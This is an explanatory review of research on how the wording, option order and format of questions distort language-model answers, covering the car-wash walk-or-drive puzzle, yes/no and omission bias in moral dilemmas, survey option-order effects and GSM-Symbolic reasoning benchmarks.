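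Switching one model's thinking on and off is a cleaner comparison than o3 against GPT-4o, which differ in many other ways. But this difference in method doesn't explain the disagreement, because Jang and colleagues also compared separate OpenAI models and again found the reasoning model worse (29.5% for o4-mini and 48.4% for GPT-4o). The choice of puzzles may matter more. Their 80 questions come from only ten puzzle ideas, so a few puzzles that lead models to second-guess themselves could have a large influence. The effect also wasn't universal, since the reasoning model QwQ-32B did better than the ordinary model they paired it with (38.4% compared with 30.2%). Running both sets of puzzles on the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of puzzles.

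### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 someone asked on the social network Mastodon whether they should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the post recommended walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, report that only five of the 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly every time.

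This is closely related to a template artifact but not strictly one, because the distance is part of the question's content. Most walk-or-drive questions depend on distance, and the familiar phrasing may prompt the model to decide by distance even when the errand makes it irrelevant.

Li and colleagues tested this with seven open-weight models by varying the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance d they measured a score s(d), the log-odds of "walk" over "drive" in a direct answer, which is positive when the model favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model understood that the car must come along, its score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance. If the errand were just one more influence on the answer, the two curves would have the same shape and differ by a roughly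 constant amount δ:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ.

In an invented example, a coffee shop 100 metres away scores +6 and δ is −3. A car wash at the same distance then scores +3, which means a 95% chance of "walk". At 5 kilometres, the coffee shop scores −2 and the car wash −5, so the model answers "drive" and appears to have understood.

The models followed the second pattern. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 in every model, and the errand lowered the score by 2.0 to 10.1. Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but its score still fell as the distance grew. It had only a weak preference for walking to get coffee 10 metres away (+0.9), so a shift of −2.5 was enough to make it choose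 driving.

Li and colleagues also masked or replaced parts of the question. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the errand had smaller effects in no consistent direction. The gap between the two effects depended heavily on the replacement text, so the researchers base their conclusions on the sweep.

The models' answers changed smoothly with distance, as they would if the models were applying a default. If they were recalling one particular text, their answers would not vary so regularly, and they made the same mistake about filling a tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre. The default is sensible for most short trips, but the models failed to check whether it applied. The sweep measured only direct answers, so it can't show whether the models would make that check with a chain of thought.

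### When "drive" is also a habit

A model may answer "drive" because it accounted for the car, or just because it tends to pick the cautious option. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday decisions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. Replacing "couch" with "lamp", for example, changes whether a person can carry the item. Human raters had to agree that the edit reversed the better choice. The table covers six of the study's eleven respondents and shows how often each chose the action that satisfies the requirement, such as driving.

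| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first on a test made up only of car-wash questions, but it came fourth when both halves of each pair counted. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs stayed in the test.

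Models still had trouble when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. They chose correctly in 73% of those cases (47% for GPT-5.4), compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average. Models could reason before answering if their default settings allowed it.

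Adding "Think step by step" changed the difference score by no more than 0.013 in any of the four models that Li and colleagues tried it on. An instruction to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable induced the opposite habit in DeepSeek R1, which applied absent requirements 31 percentage points more often. A model used for grading erred in the same direction. Given a description of the requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when the requirement did not apply.

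### One answer structure, contrary effects

An instruction about the form of the answer can change the result much more. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question with a distance of 100 metres. When the prompt only gave the model the role of an expert adviser, none of its 20 answers were correct. When the prompt also required the STAR structure (Situation, Task, Action, Result), a format from job interviews, 17 of 20 were correct. When it instead supplied facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, only 6 of 20 were correct.

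Jo attributes the improvement to the Task step, where the model writes down what it has to accomplish before recommending anything. The stated task was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct responses and about the person in the three wrong ones. This correlation fits Jo's explanation, but a model that was already going to recommend driving might also have described the task as getting the car there.

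The same structure did not help Qwen3-8B. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo collected 210 responses from this model under five prompts, with thinking on and off, and 194 recommended walking. With the adviser role alone, 36 of 40 sampled responses were wrong, 90% in each mode. With STAR added, all 40 were wrong. The increase has a p-value of about 0.12, so it is safer to conclude that STAR failed to help Qwen than that it did harm. Jo suggests that the compulsory "Action:" line fixes the answer early, but Claude had to fill in the same line.

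A more likely reason for the contrast is that stating the goal helps only if the model includes the car in it. In a typical Qwen response, the chain of thought compared walking speed, weather and effort, and briefly mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, but did not settle where it was. The response then filled in the STAR headings and recommended walking.

The rest of the prompt can also cancel the benefit. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the short STAR prompt. When the same instructions were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview-coaching product, it scored 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo blames directives such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before it reasons.

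One response from a separate trial shows how this can happen. It opened with "Short answer: Walk", but after working through the STAR steps, it stated that the car had to be there and recommended driving. Jo calls the reasoning that follows such an early answer post-hoc rationalisation, but here it corrected the answer. The long prompts also added a persona and a word limit, so the order of answer and reasoning may not be the only cause. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the newer model's perfect score may be due as much to the model itself as to the STAR structure.

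### A short limit and an early signal

A short token limit made thinking look more helpful than it was in the Qwen3-8B experiment. In the first run, Jo limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and the rate of wrong answers was 45% to 95%, depending on the prompt. But 31 of the thinking responses ran out of tokens before giving an answer, so they weren't counted as wrong. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the rates rose to between 85% and 100% and the apparent benefit disappeared. Thinking may still have helped slightly, as it produced nine of the ten correct answers.

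Jo then looked for the answer in Qwen's internal states, using an activation oracle rather than training a probe. The oracle is a language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. Just before Qwen named its choice, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of 16 responses that recommended walking and in 5 of 6 that recommended driving. It answered "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated texts, so the result was not just a bias toward that word.

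These results are preliminary, as Jo says, and come from 22 responses to one question. The clearest signal comes just before the recommendation, when the model may already have written a long chain of thought, so it does not show that the model settled on an answer before reasoning. The reading was "walk" in 6 of the 16 cases at the start of the response, and the rise to 10 could be chance.

The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. Jo checked it on activations from the words in which Qwen recommended walking. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 11 of 16 when asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive. Anyone who had used only the open question would have concluded that the activations held no sign of the answer.

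### Which models still fail?

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the newest models in these studies, often miss obstacles of this kind when a question is full of practical detail. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues wrote 1,145 requests that can't work as described, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each includes numbers that suggest a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not go along with the plan. Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 45.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 14.4%.

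These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected the requests to make a strong model fail. The reasons for failure are more informative. GPT-5.5 carried out the request without raising the problem 32.4% of the time, and recognised the problem but complied anyway another 21.7% of the time. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem and still complied in 44.0% of all responses. Some of these models may have taken the request as hypothetical or put helpfulness first.

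Wu and colleagues took cases of knowing compliance and asked models about the same facts without the original task. The models could often supply the missing common sense, so the knowledge was usually available. However, removing the distracting plan also directs attention to the one fact that matters, so the result does not explain why the models failed to act on it earlier.

Success on one kind of familiar question doesn't predict success on another. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden requirement in Li and colleagues' pairs, but it solved only about a third of the altered riddles, which it answered without a thinking mode. GPT-5.4 did poorly on both. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on the riddles and fairly well on the pairs, but in 17% of cases it applied a requirement that wasn't there.

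## Does the form of a question decide the values a model reports?

The form of a question can decide which value a model reports, mostly when the model has no strong preference between the options. Stronger preferences tend to stay the same when the form changes.

Artifacts are harder to detect in answers about values because the questions have no answer key. If a model answers No to both a factual question and its reverse, a researcher can check a map or an encyclopaedia to see which answer is wrong, but nobody can look up whether a doctor should help a patient die. A researcher can detect an artifact there only by asking the question in more than one form and finding that the answers conflict.

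### Saying No to both courses

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave moral dilemmas to people and to four models, and asked separately about a course of action and its opposite. Some pairs of questions asked whether the respondent approved of a plan and whether they opposed it. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate needs help. Answering No to both "Do you leave the meeting?" and "Do you stay in it?" gives that person no usable advice.

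On everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, this yes/no bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. The models also showed omission bias, a preference for the option that requires no action. They chose to help others about half the time when helping meant changing course, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

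*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a further experiment on the source of the biases. The chat version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that training for chat may introduce or amplify the biases. That is plausible for moral questions, but it doesn't explain yes/no bias in general, since on short reading questions Bhatt and Ivanova's correction helped the base version of Llama 3.1 8B far more than the instruction-tuned one.

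### Separating the word, its place and the verdict

A model that answers No to both questions may favour the word "No", the answer printed last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. An ordinary yes/no question can't separate these preferences, because answering No fits all three. Haonan Huang separated them in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty dilemmas. Huang ran the models in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings and collected 1.35 million answers. In each dilemma, one course of action does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule.

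One of the dilemmas concerns a lifeboat. Suppose the captain could save most of the passengers by forcing a few overboard, and a model gives these invented answers:

| Question | Permitted answers, as printed | Chance of Yes | Chance of endorsing the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of it? | yes or no | 30% | 30% |
| Do you oppose it? | yes or no | 20% | 80% |
| Do you approve of it? | no or yes | 50% | 50% |
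| Do you oppose it? | no or yes | 40% | 60% |

A researcher who asked only one of these questions could report anything from 30% to 80% support. Let p₊ be the chance of endorsing the sacrifice when that takes a Yes, and p₋ the chance when it takes a No. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and yes/no bias = p₊ − p₋.

The stance and the bias both run from −1 to +1. The stance is 0.1 in either printed order, so the model very slightly favours the sacrifice. The bias is −0.5 when "yes" comes first and −0.1 when "no" does. The average of the two biases, −0.3, is the model's pull towards the word "No", which doesn't depend on the order. Half the difference between them, −0.2, is its pull towards whichever word is printed last. The two pulls add up when "No" is printed last and partly cancel when it is printed first.

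The word term still mixes a preference for the word "No" with a preference for rejecting proposals. Huang therefore also had the models reply with a letter, where A meant yes and B meant no, or the other way round. Combined with both verbs and both printed orders, this gives eight versions of each dilemma. A model attached to affirming would choose whichever letter stands for yes, whether asked if it approves or if it opposes, which Huang calls verdict attachment. This does not fully separate the two preferences, since the instructions still contain the words "yes" and "no".

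The models also rated how acceptable each course of action was on 24 versions of a numerical scale, as a check that did not rely on yes/no answers. Subtracting one rating from the other gives a second measure of stance, also from −1 to +1. This measure varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions, whereas the yes/no bias reached 0.9.

### Which models showed which bias

The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet. Three configurations show how different the biases can be. Negative numbers mean a pull towards "No" or towards the word printed last. The first column is the sum of the next two, apart from rounding.

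| Configuration | Bias when "yes" is printed first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 came close to answering No regardless of whether the question was about approving or opposing. The exact figure is uncertain because unreadable replies left only 43% of its planned sets of matching yes/no questions complete.

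GPT-5.6 Luna would pass an ordinary test with reversed questions, but it had the largest verdict attachment of any model. This held for five sets of labels at each of three reasoning levels. However, the size of the attachment depends on how the question is reversed. When Huang asked complete questions about opposite actions instead of changing one verb, Luna's attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The larger figure may reflect how Luna treats the verbs "approve" and "oppose". Someone torn over the lifeboat could answer yes to both questions because they partly approve and partly oppose.

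All 23 configurations had at least one bias whose confidence interval excluded zero, and 20 still did after correcting for the number of comparisons and ignoring effects of 0.05 or less. Newer models were not reliably less biased. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 had verdict attachments of +0.26 and +0.32 in its two configurations.

A small average bias doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a test may contain few dilemmas on which the model is undecided. Huang describes the two endorsement rates with the formula

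p± = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where σ converts log-odds into a probability, θ is the stance from the ratings, m is the pull of the form and s measures how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. As in the earlier illustration, the same pull changes the answer far less when the model has a strong preference.

GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so the word could easily have changed its answers, but it had almost no effect. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its small average bias is weak evidence that the word doesn't affect it.

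### What reasoning changed

Reasoning reduced the largest biases, moving the overall yes/no bias towards zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. But it did not reduce every component. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the maximum reasoning setting cut the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02, but the pull of the word remained. Luna's overall bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three reasoning levels while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22, an improvement that a simple reversal test would not detect.

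A model's reasoning setting is a poor guide to how much it reasoned. Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning on 96.5% of calls at its low setting, and a median of seven reasoning tokens when it had a budget of 8,000. A comparison of "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" can therefore involve two sets of direct answers.

### Inaction, or just the word "No"?

Omission bias is harder to interpret because a preference for inaction could be a moral view. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* explains that in standard dilemmas, the option that saves more lives is usually the one that requires acting, so rejecting it may reflect either a preference for inaction or less concern for the number of lives saved.

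In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) vary what happens if nobody intervenes. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will euthanize it only if the driver says so, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to euthanize it, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that answers based on the outcome should say Yes to one question and No to the other. Lee and colleagues count No to both as omission bias and Yes to both as action bias.

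| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

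The larger model in each family was more consistent. A model that answered Yes or No at random would favour the same outcome on half the scenarios, so the smallest Gemma and Llama models did worse than chance. These rates are higher than they would be on typical dilemmas. The researchers had a language model play five kinds of moral philosopher and kept the 218 of 657 scenarios on which the five disagreed about the outcome. The eight models answered No to both on about 30% of those scenarios, compared with 17% of a random sample from the full set.

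The test can show that a model favours an outcome whichever way the default runs. It can't show why a model answers No twice, because "No" means inaction in both versions. A model attached to the word would get the same score as one that objects to intervening. Two further questions, in which inaction takes a Yes, would separate them:

| Question | Wants the deer euthanized | Wants the deer left alive | Prefers not to intervene | Favours the word "No" |
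|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will you have your friend euthanize it? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Will you leave it as it is? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Will you stop your friend? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Given the strong pull of "No" in some of Huang's models, part of the measured omission bias could well be a word bias.

Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts meant to reduce the bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or for a moral principle before the answer, lowered the average rate of No to both and made outcomes more consistent, but produced more cases of Yes to both. Asking the model to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, or to imagine the opposite version, raised the rate of No to both. The researchers suggest that once a model has written an answer favouring inaction, its later reasoning may rationalise that answer.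 This would be post-hoc reasoning, but the prompt made the model commit early, so the result doesn't show that models do this unprompted.

### One trolley, several verdicts

A change of wording can also alter whether a model answers at all. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two OpenAI models whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, where pulling it diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o said Yes 41.5% of the time and the reasoning model o1-mini 99.2%, which seemed to show that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

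Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with four wordings in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*. GPT-4o said Yes 14% of the time to the original question, "Should I pull the lever?", and just as often when "Yes or No" became "No or Yes". It said Yes 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. GPT-4o refused or avoided a clear answer in most of its replies to the original wording, so the 14% reflected reluctance to advise more than opposition to pulling the lever.

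The permissibility question changes the meaning as well as the form, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. A better comparison kept "Should I" and described the scenario instead of just naming it, and GPT-4o then said Yes every time.

Its answers to the related footbridge dilemma were far more stable. It never endorsed pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley in any of the four wordings. GPT-4o mini answered Yes to the original lever question 100% of the time, but it also answered Yes when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of Yes and No, so its answers are no evidence of its view of the lever.

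Even with the original wording and the same model version, GPT-4o's share of Yes answers fell from 30% to 14% in nine days.

### Surveys of opinion and culture

Option order can matter as much in opinion surveys. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, researchers asked GPT-3.5 for its political orientation about a thousand times with the options in each of two orders. The answer was "strongly conservative" 99.6% of the time when that option came last, and "strongly liberal" 99.3% of the time when the list was reversed.

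GPT-3.5 was not unusual for its time. Didenko and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which 43 models favoured the option labelled "A" on survey questions, even when the options were in random order. Once the researchers corrected for order and labels, the models' answers were closer to random choice. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to shift models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about models' morals did not hold up.

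Researchers usually correct for option order by averaging over both orders (counterbalancing), as Huang did. Without an answer key, they can't check whether accuracy depends on position, but they can still measure how often swapping the options changes the model's answer (the flip rate) and check that the model picks the first-listed option half the time across both orders.

GYROval, a current benchmark that Didenko and colleagues built to place models on scales such as sacred to secular, presents its options in a fixed order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where a text analysis could identify the option that raises the score, that option came second. If a model picked the secular option 80% of the time when it came second and 40% when it came first, a balanced test would report 60%, but a test with the secular option second in 91.5% of cases would report 77%.

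The researchers found no substantial order effect in a pilot study, but they did not record its size or which models it used, and they plan a counterbalanced rerun. The models' ranking was fairly stable across topics, roles, languages and temperatures. This doesn't rule out an order effect, because a preference for the second position would have raised a model's score under all of those conditions.

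Option order doesn't always matter. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had a model write an argument for a given position on a debate topic, then read the argument in a fresh session and choose the position from five options, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". GPT-4o mini recovered the original position 57.0% of the time, and 58.4% with the options reversed. But this task measures how well a model passes on someone else's view, and the argument is strong evidence for which option to choose. Shifts could also cancel out in the average. The result is encouraging for summaries of opinions, but it is weak evidence about how order affects the opinions a model reports as its own.

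### How people compare

Survey researchers have long known that the form of a question affects people's answers too. One example is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Researchers guard against it by including reversed items, such as "I am quiet" alongside "I am talkative". If people answer by content, those who score high on one kind of item score low on the other.

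Meyer and colleagues, as described by Didenko and colleagues, compared 56 models with large human samples on 29 questionnaires. The correlation between ordinary and reversed items was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, as it should be, but between +0.61 and +0.81 in models, so a model that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite. Response bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation in people's answers and 81% to 90% in models'. These shares may exaggerate the contrast. If chat models have similar personalities, they differ little in what the questionnaires measure, so even a moderate bias will account for most of the variation in their answers.

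The models' biases also do not simply copy acquiescence, which would produce too many Yes answers. Most of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested leaned towards No. Luna's verdict attachment looks more like acquiescence, but Huang warns against treating a pull towards affirming as a general tendency to agree. Correcting models' answers with adjustments taken from human surveys would therefore be risky, because the direction of the bias may differ between models.

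### When to credit a model with a value

A stated value is more credible if it stays the same when the answer word, the printed order and the labels change, and if the model also expresses it when given no options to choose from. For example, on a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash's ratings favoured the sacrifice almost as strongly as the scale allowed (+0.99), while the average for other models was −0.67. It gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, and it also argued for the sacrifice in its own words, so the form of the question did not produce this view.

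Free text is a practical alternative to a yes/no question. Huang had the models state a decision in their own words and had two other models judge which course each had chosen. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never recorded opposite decisions for the same reply. The decisions also agreed well with the numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). A study that must use yes/no questions should at least report refusals separately, since excluding them would have hidden most of GPT-4o's responses to the trolley problem.

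Even a model that answers consistently across forms could have memorised a standard answer to a famous dilemma. Huang's dilemmas come from published research, and their stories never changed. A further test would change morally relevant facts, such as how many people the lifeboat can hold, and check whether the answer changes in a sensible direction.

A model can also express a value consistently in one setting but not in another. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which models' stated values correlated weakly, below 0.3, with their behaviour in a donation task. In another study, models' answers to a values questionnaire had a median correlation of 0.04 with what they wrote when completing described situations. Huang's much higher figure comes from asking about the same dilemmas in two ways, so it is evidence that a model has a view on those dilemmas, but not that it has a general moral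 outlook.

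## How far do template artifacts distort capability scores?

Rewording mathematics problems without changing their numbers lowers accuracy by about one percentage point for leading models from 2025 and by more than ten for some small models. Larger drops usually have other causes as well, such as harder arithmetic or a program that misreads replies. Rankings can change even when scores barely move, because the best models often score within a point or two of each other.

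### How GSM-Symbolic turns one problem into many

GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, has been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen its questions in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, turns 100 of these problems, including the earlier one about a cook, into symbolic templates to test whether models can still solve them when the names and numbers change.

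That template has slots for the cook's name (Sophia, Claire and others) and the food (such as shrimps, onions or clams). The cook can peel 4 to 15 items a minute and sauté a batch of 20 to 50 in 5 to 20 minutes. The total number of items ranges from 60 to 200. The solution has the same steps whatever the values, so a model that understands those steps should solve every version, while remembering the published answer helps only on the original.

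The researchers filled each template 50 times to produce 5,000 variants. They tested 25 models, reported that scores were consistently lower on the variants than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz and colleagues reran the test on 20 of those models, all open-weight and with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They left out the four OpenAI models in the original study. For each model they fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences in difficulty between templates:

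log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × variant + u.

Here "variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, and b is the effect of being a variant. The term u is each template's difficulty, regardless of the names and numbers in it. The odds ratio is e^b. If it is 0.23, a problem with a 50% chance of being answered correctly in its original form has only a 19% chance as a variant.

To measure uncertainty, the researchers resampled whole templates and refitted the regression 2,000 times. The p-value is twice the share of fits in which b had the less common sign. Eight of the 20 models had a p-value below 0.05, but only phi-2 remained significant after correction for the 20 tests.

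The table shows these eight models. The last column gives the odds ratio, corrected for the size of the numbers in each problem, with p-values in brackets.

| Model | Originals correct | Variants correct | Odds ratio | Corrected for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
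| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |

The other 12 results don't show that those models are robust, because a test with only 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of several points. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, for example, lost 7.1 points with a p-value of 0.078. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio ran from 0.21 to 1.07, which includes both a severe loss and a slight gain.

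Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average score across all 20 fell by 5.3 points. Such a lopsided result would almost never happen if each model were equally likely to rise or fall. But all 20 answered the same 100 original questions, and if those are easier than the variants, every model will tend to score lower on the variants.

The originals do seem to be somewhat easier. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of a problem's numbers by adding their base-10 logarithms. In the cook problem, the values 6, 30, 10 and 90 give 5.2, while 15, 45, 17 and 180 give 6.3. Each one-unit increase in this sum multiplied phi-2's odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so moving from the first set to the second would cut the odds by about a quarter.

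When the researchers added this measure of number size to the regression, the effect of the variants was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. They say number size accounts for half of the cases, but it does not explain the whole drop in each of the four. On the log-odds scale, the correction removed about half of the effect in Phi-3.5-mini and only about a fifth in gemma-2b, whose p-value happened to cross the significance threshold.

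### Changing the worked examples

Each prompt also contained eight worked examples. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions in these examples in four ways, two in ordinary language and two as Python code, without changing the problems. For five of the eight models, the variants no longer had a significant effect under any of the four rewrites.

The gap between originals and variants narrowed for different reasons in different models. With a fixed layout that listed the given quantities first, gemma-2-9b's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 71.2% on the variants but only from 69% to 72% on the originals. When phi-2 wrote code that a program then ran, it scored 66.6% on the variants and 63% on the originals, so its errors had mostly been in arithmetic. Llama-3-8B's gap narrowed partly because its accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21% when the examples used simpler wording, and many of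 its replies were empty.

Changing the form of the examples caused that 34-point fall, which is larger than any drop in the dispute about variants. Llama-3-8B may depend more on the examples because it is a base model without instruction tuning.

Długosz and colleagues conclude that the original claim about reasoning was premature, and their results support that. The results don't rule out recall, however. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

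### Newer models on school problems

On the same 100 problems, stronger models hardly react to changes of wording or layout. Golsefid tested four models with a score that gives more weight to heavily altered problems:

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
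| Typing errors | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

The stronger models still struggled with conflicting instructions and with problems that had impossible premises. The three models other than Phi-4-mini recognised an impossible premise only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise tended to calculate an answer. This resembles the mistakes with altered riddles, where a familiar kind of question led models to give a familiar kind of answer. But an impossible problem differs from the original in content, so the failure is not purely an effect of form.

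In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) made larger changes by having language models write a new story around the same calculation, for instance turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour. They also applied this method to GSM-Symbolic and to GSM-Plus, which adds distracting sentences and changes the arithmetic. They tested 12 models, two of them at two reasoning settings. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to GSM8K, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort.

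| Type of variant | Average of 14 set-ups | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −1.2 | −0.1 | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| GSM-Symbolic | −2.4 | −1.3 | −5.2 | −0.9 |
| New story | −4.0 | −2.6 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| GSM-Plus | −5.4 | −3.8 | −6.5 | −4.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic with new story | −8.3 | −7.6 | −11.8 | −6.7 |
| GSM-Plus with new story | −13.5 | −9.1 | −18.4 | −11.5 |

The losses in the lower rows partly result from how the researchers chose the problems. They tried each new story on three older models and discarded many of those on which all three agreed, because such problems were probably easy. With the strictest filter, accuracy fell by about 28% of its original value on average. The figures are for a deliberately difficult selection, not for problems rewritten at random.

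Some rewrites also changed a problem's difficulty as well as its form. In one version of a shopping problem, a customer starts with $1,100 and ends with $11 in change. In another, the customer ends with 1% of the starting money. The answer is the same, but the second version needs an extra step, and models often did worse on it.

Singh and colleagues found a sign that models were recalling answers. Some faulty rewrites changed a question's numbers so that the listed answer was no longer correct, but models sometimes gave that answer anyway. The method also lowered scores by about 5% on a public reasoning test from 2022 but not on one released in late 2025, which is also consistent with recall. With so few tests, though, the effect of a test's age is hard to separate from the effect of its question type.

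### Competition problems

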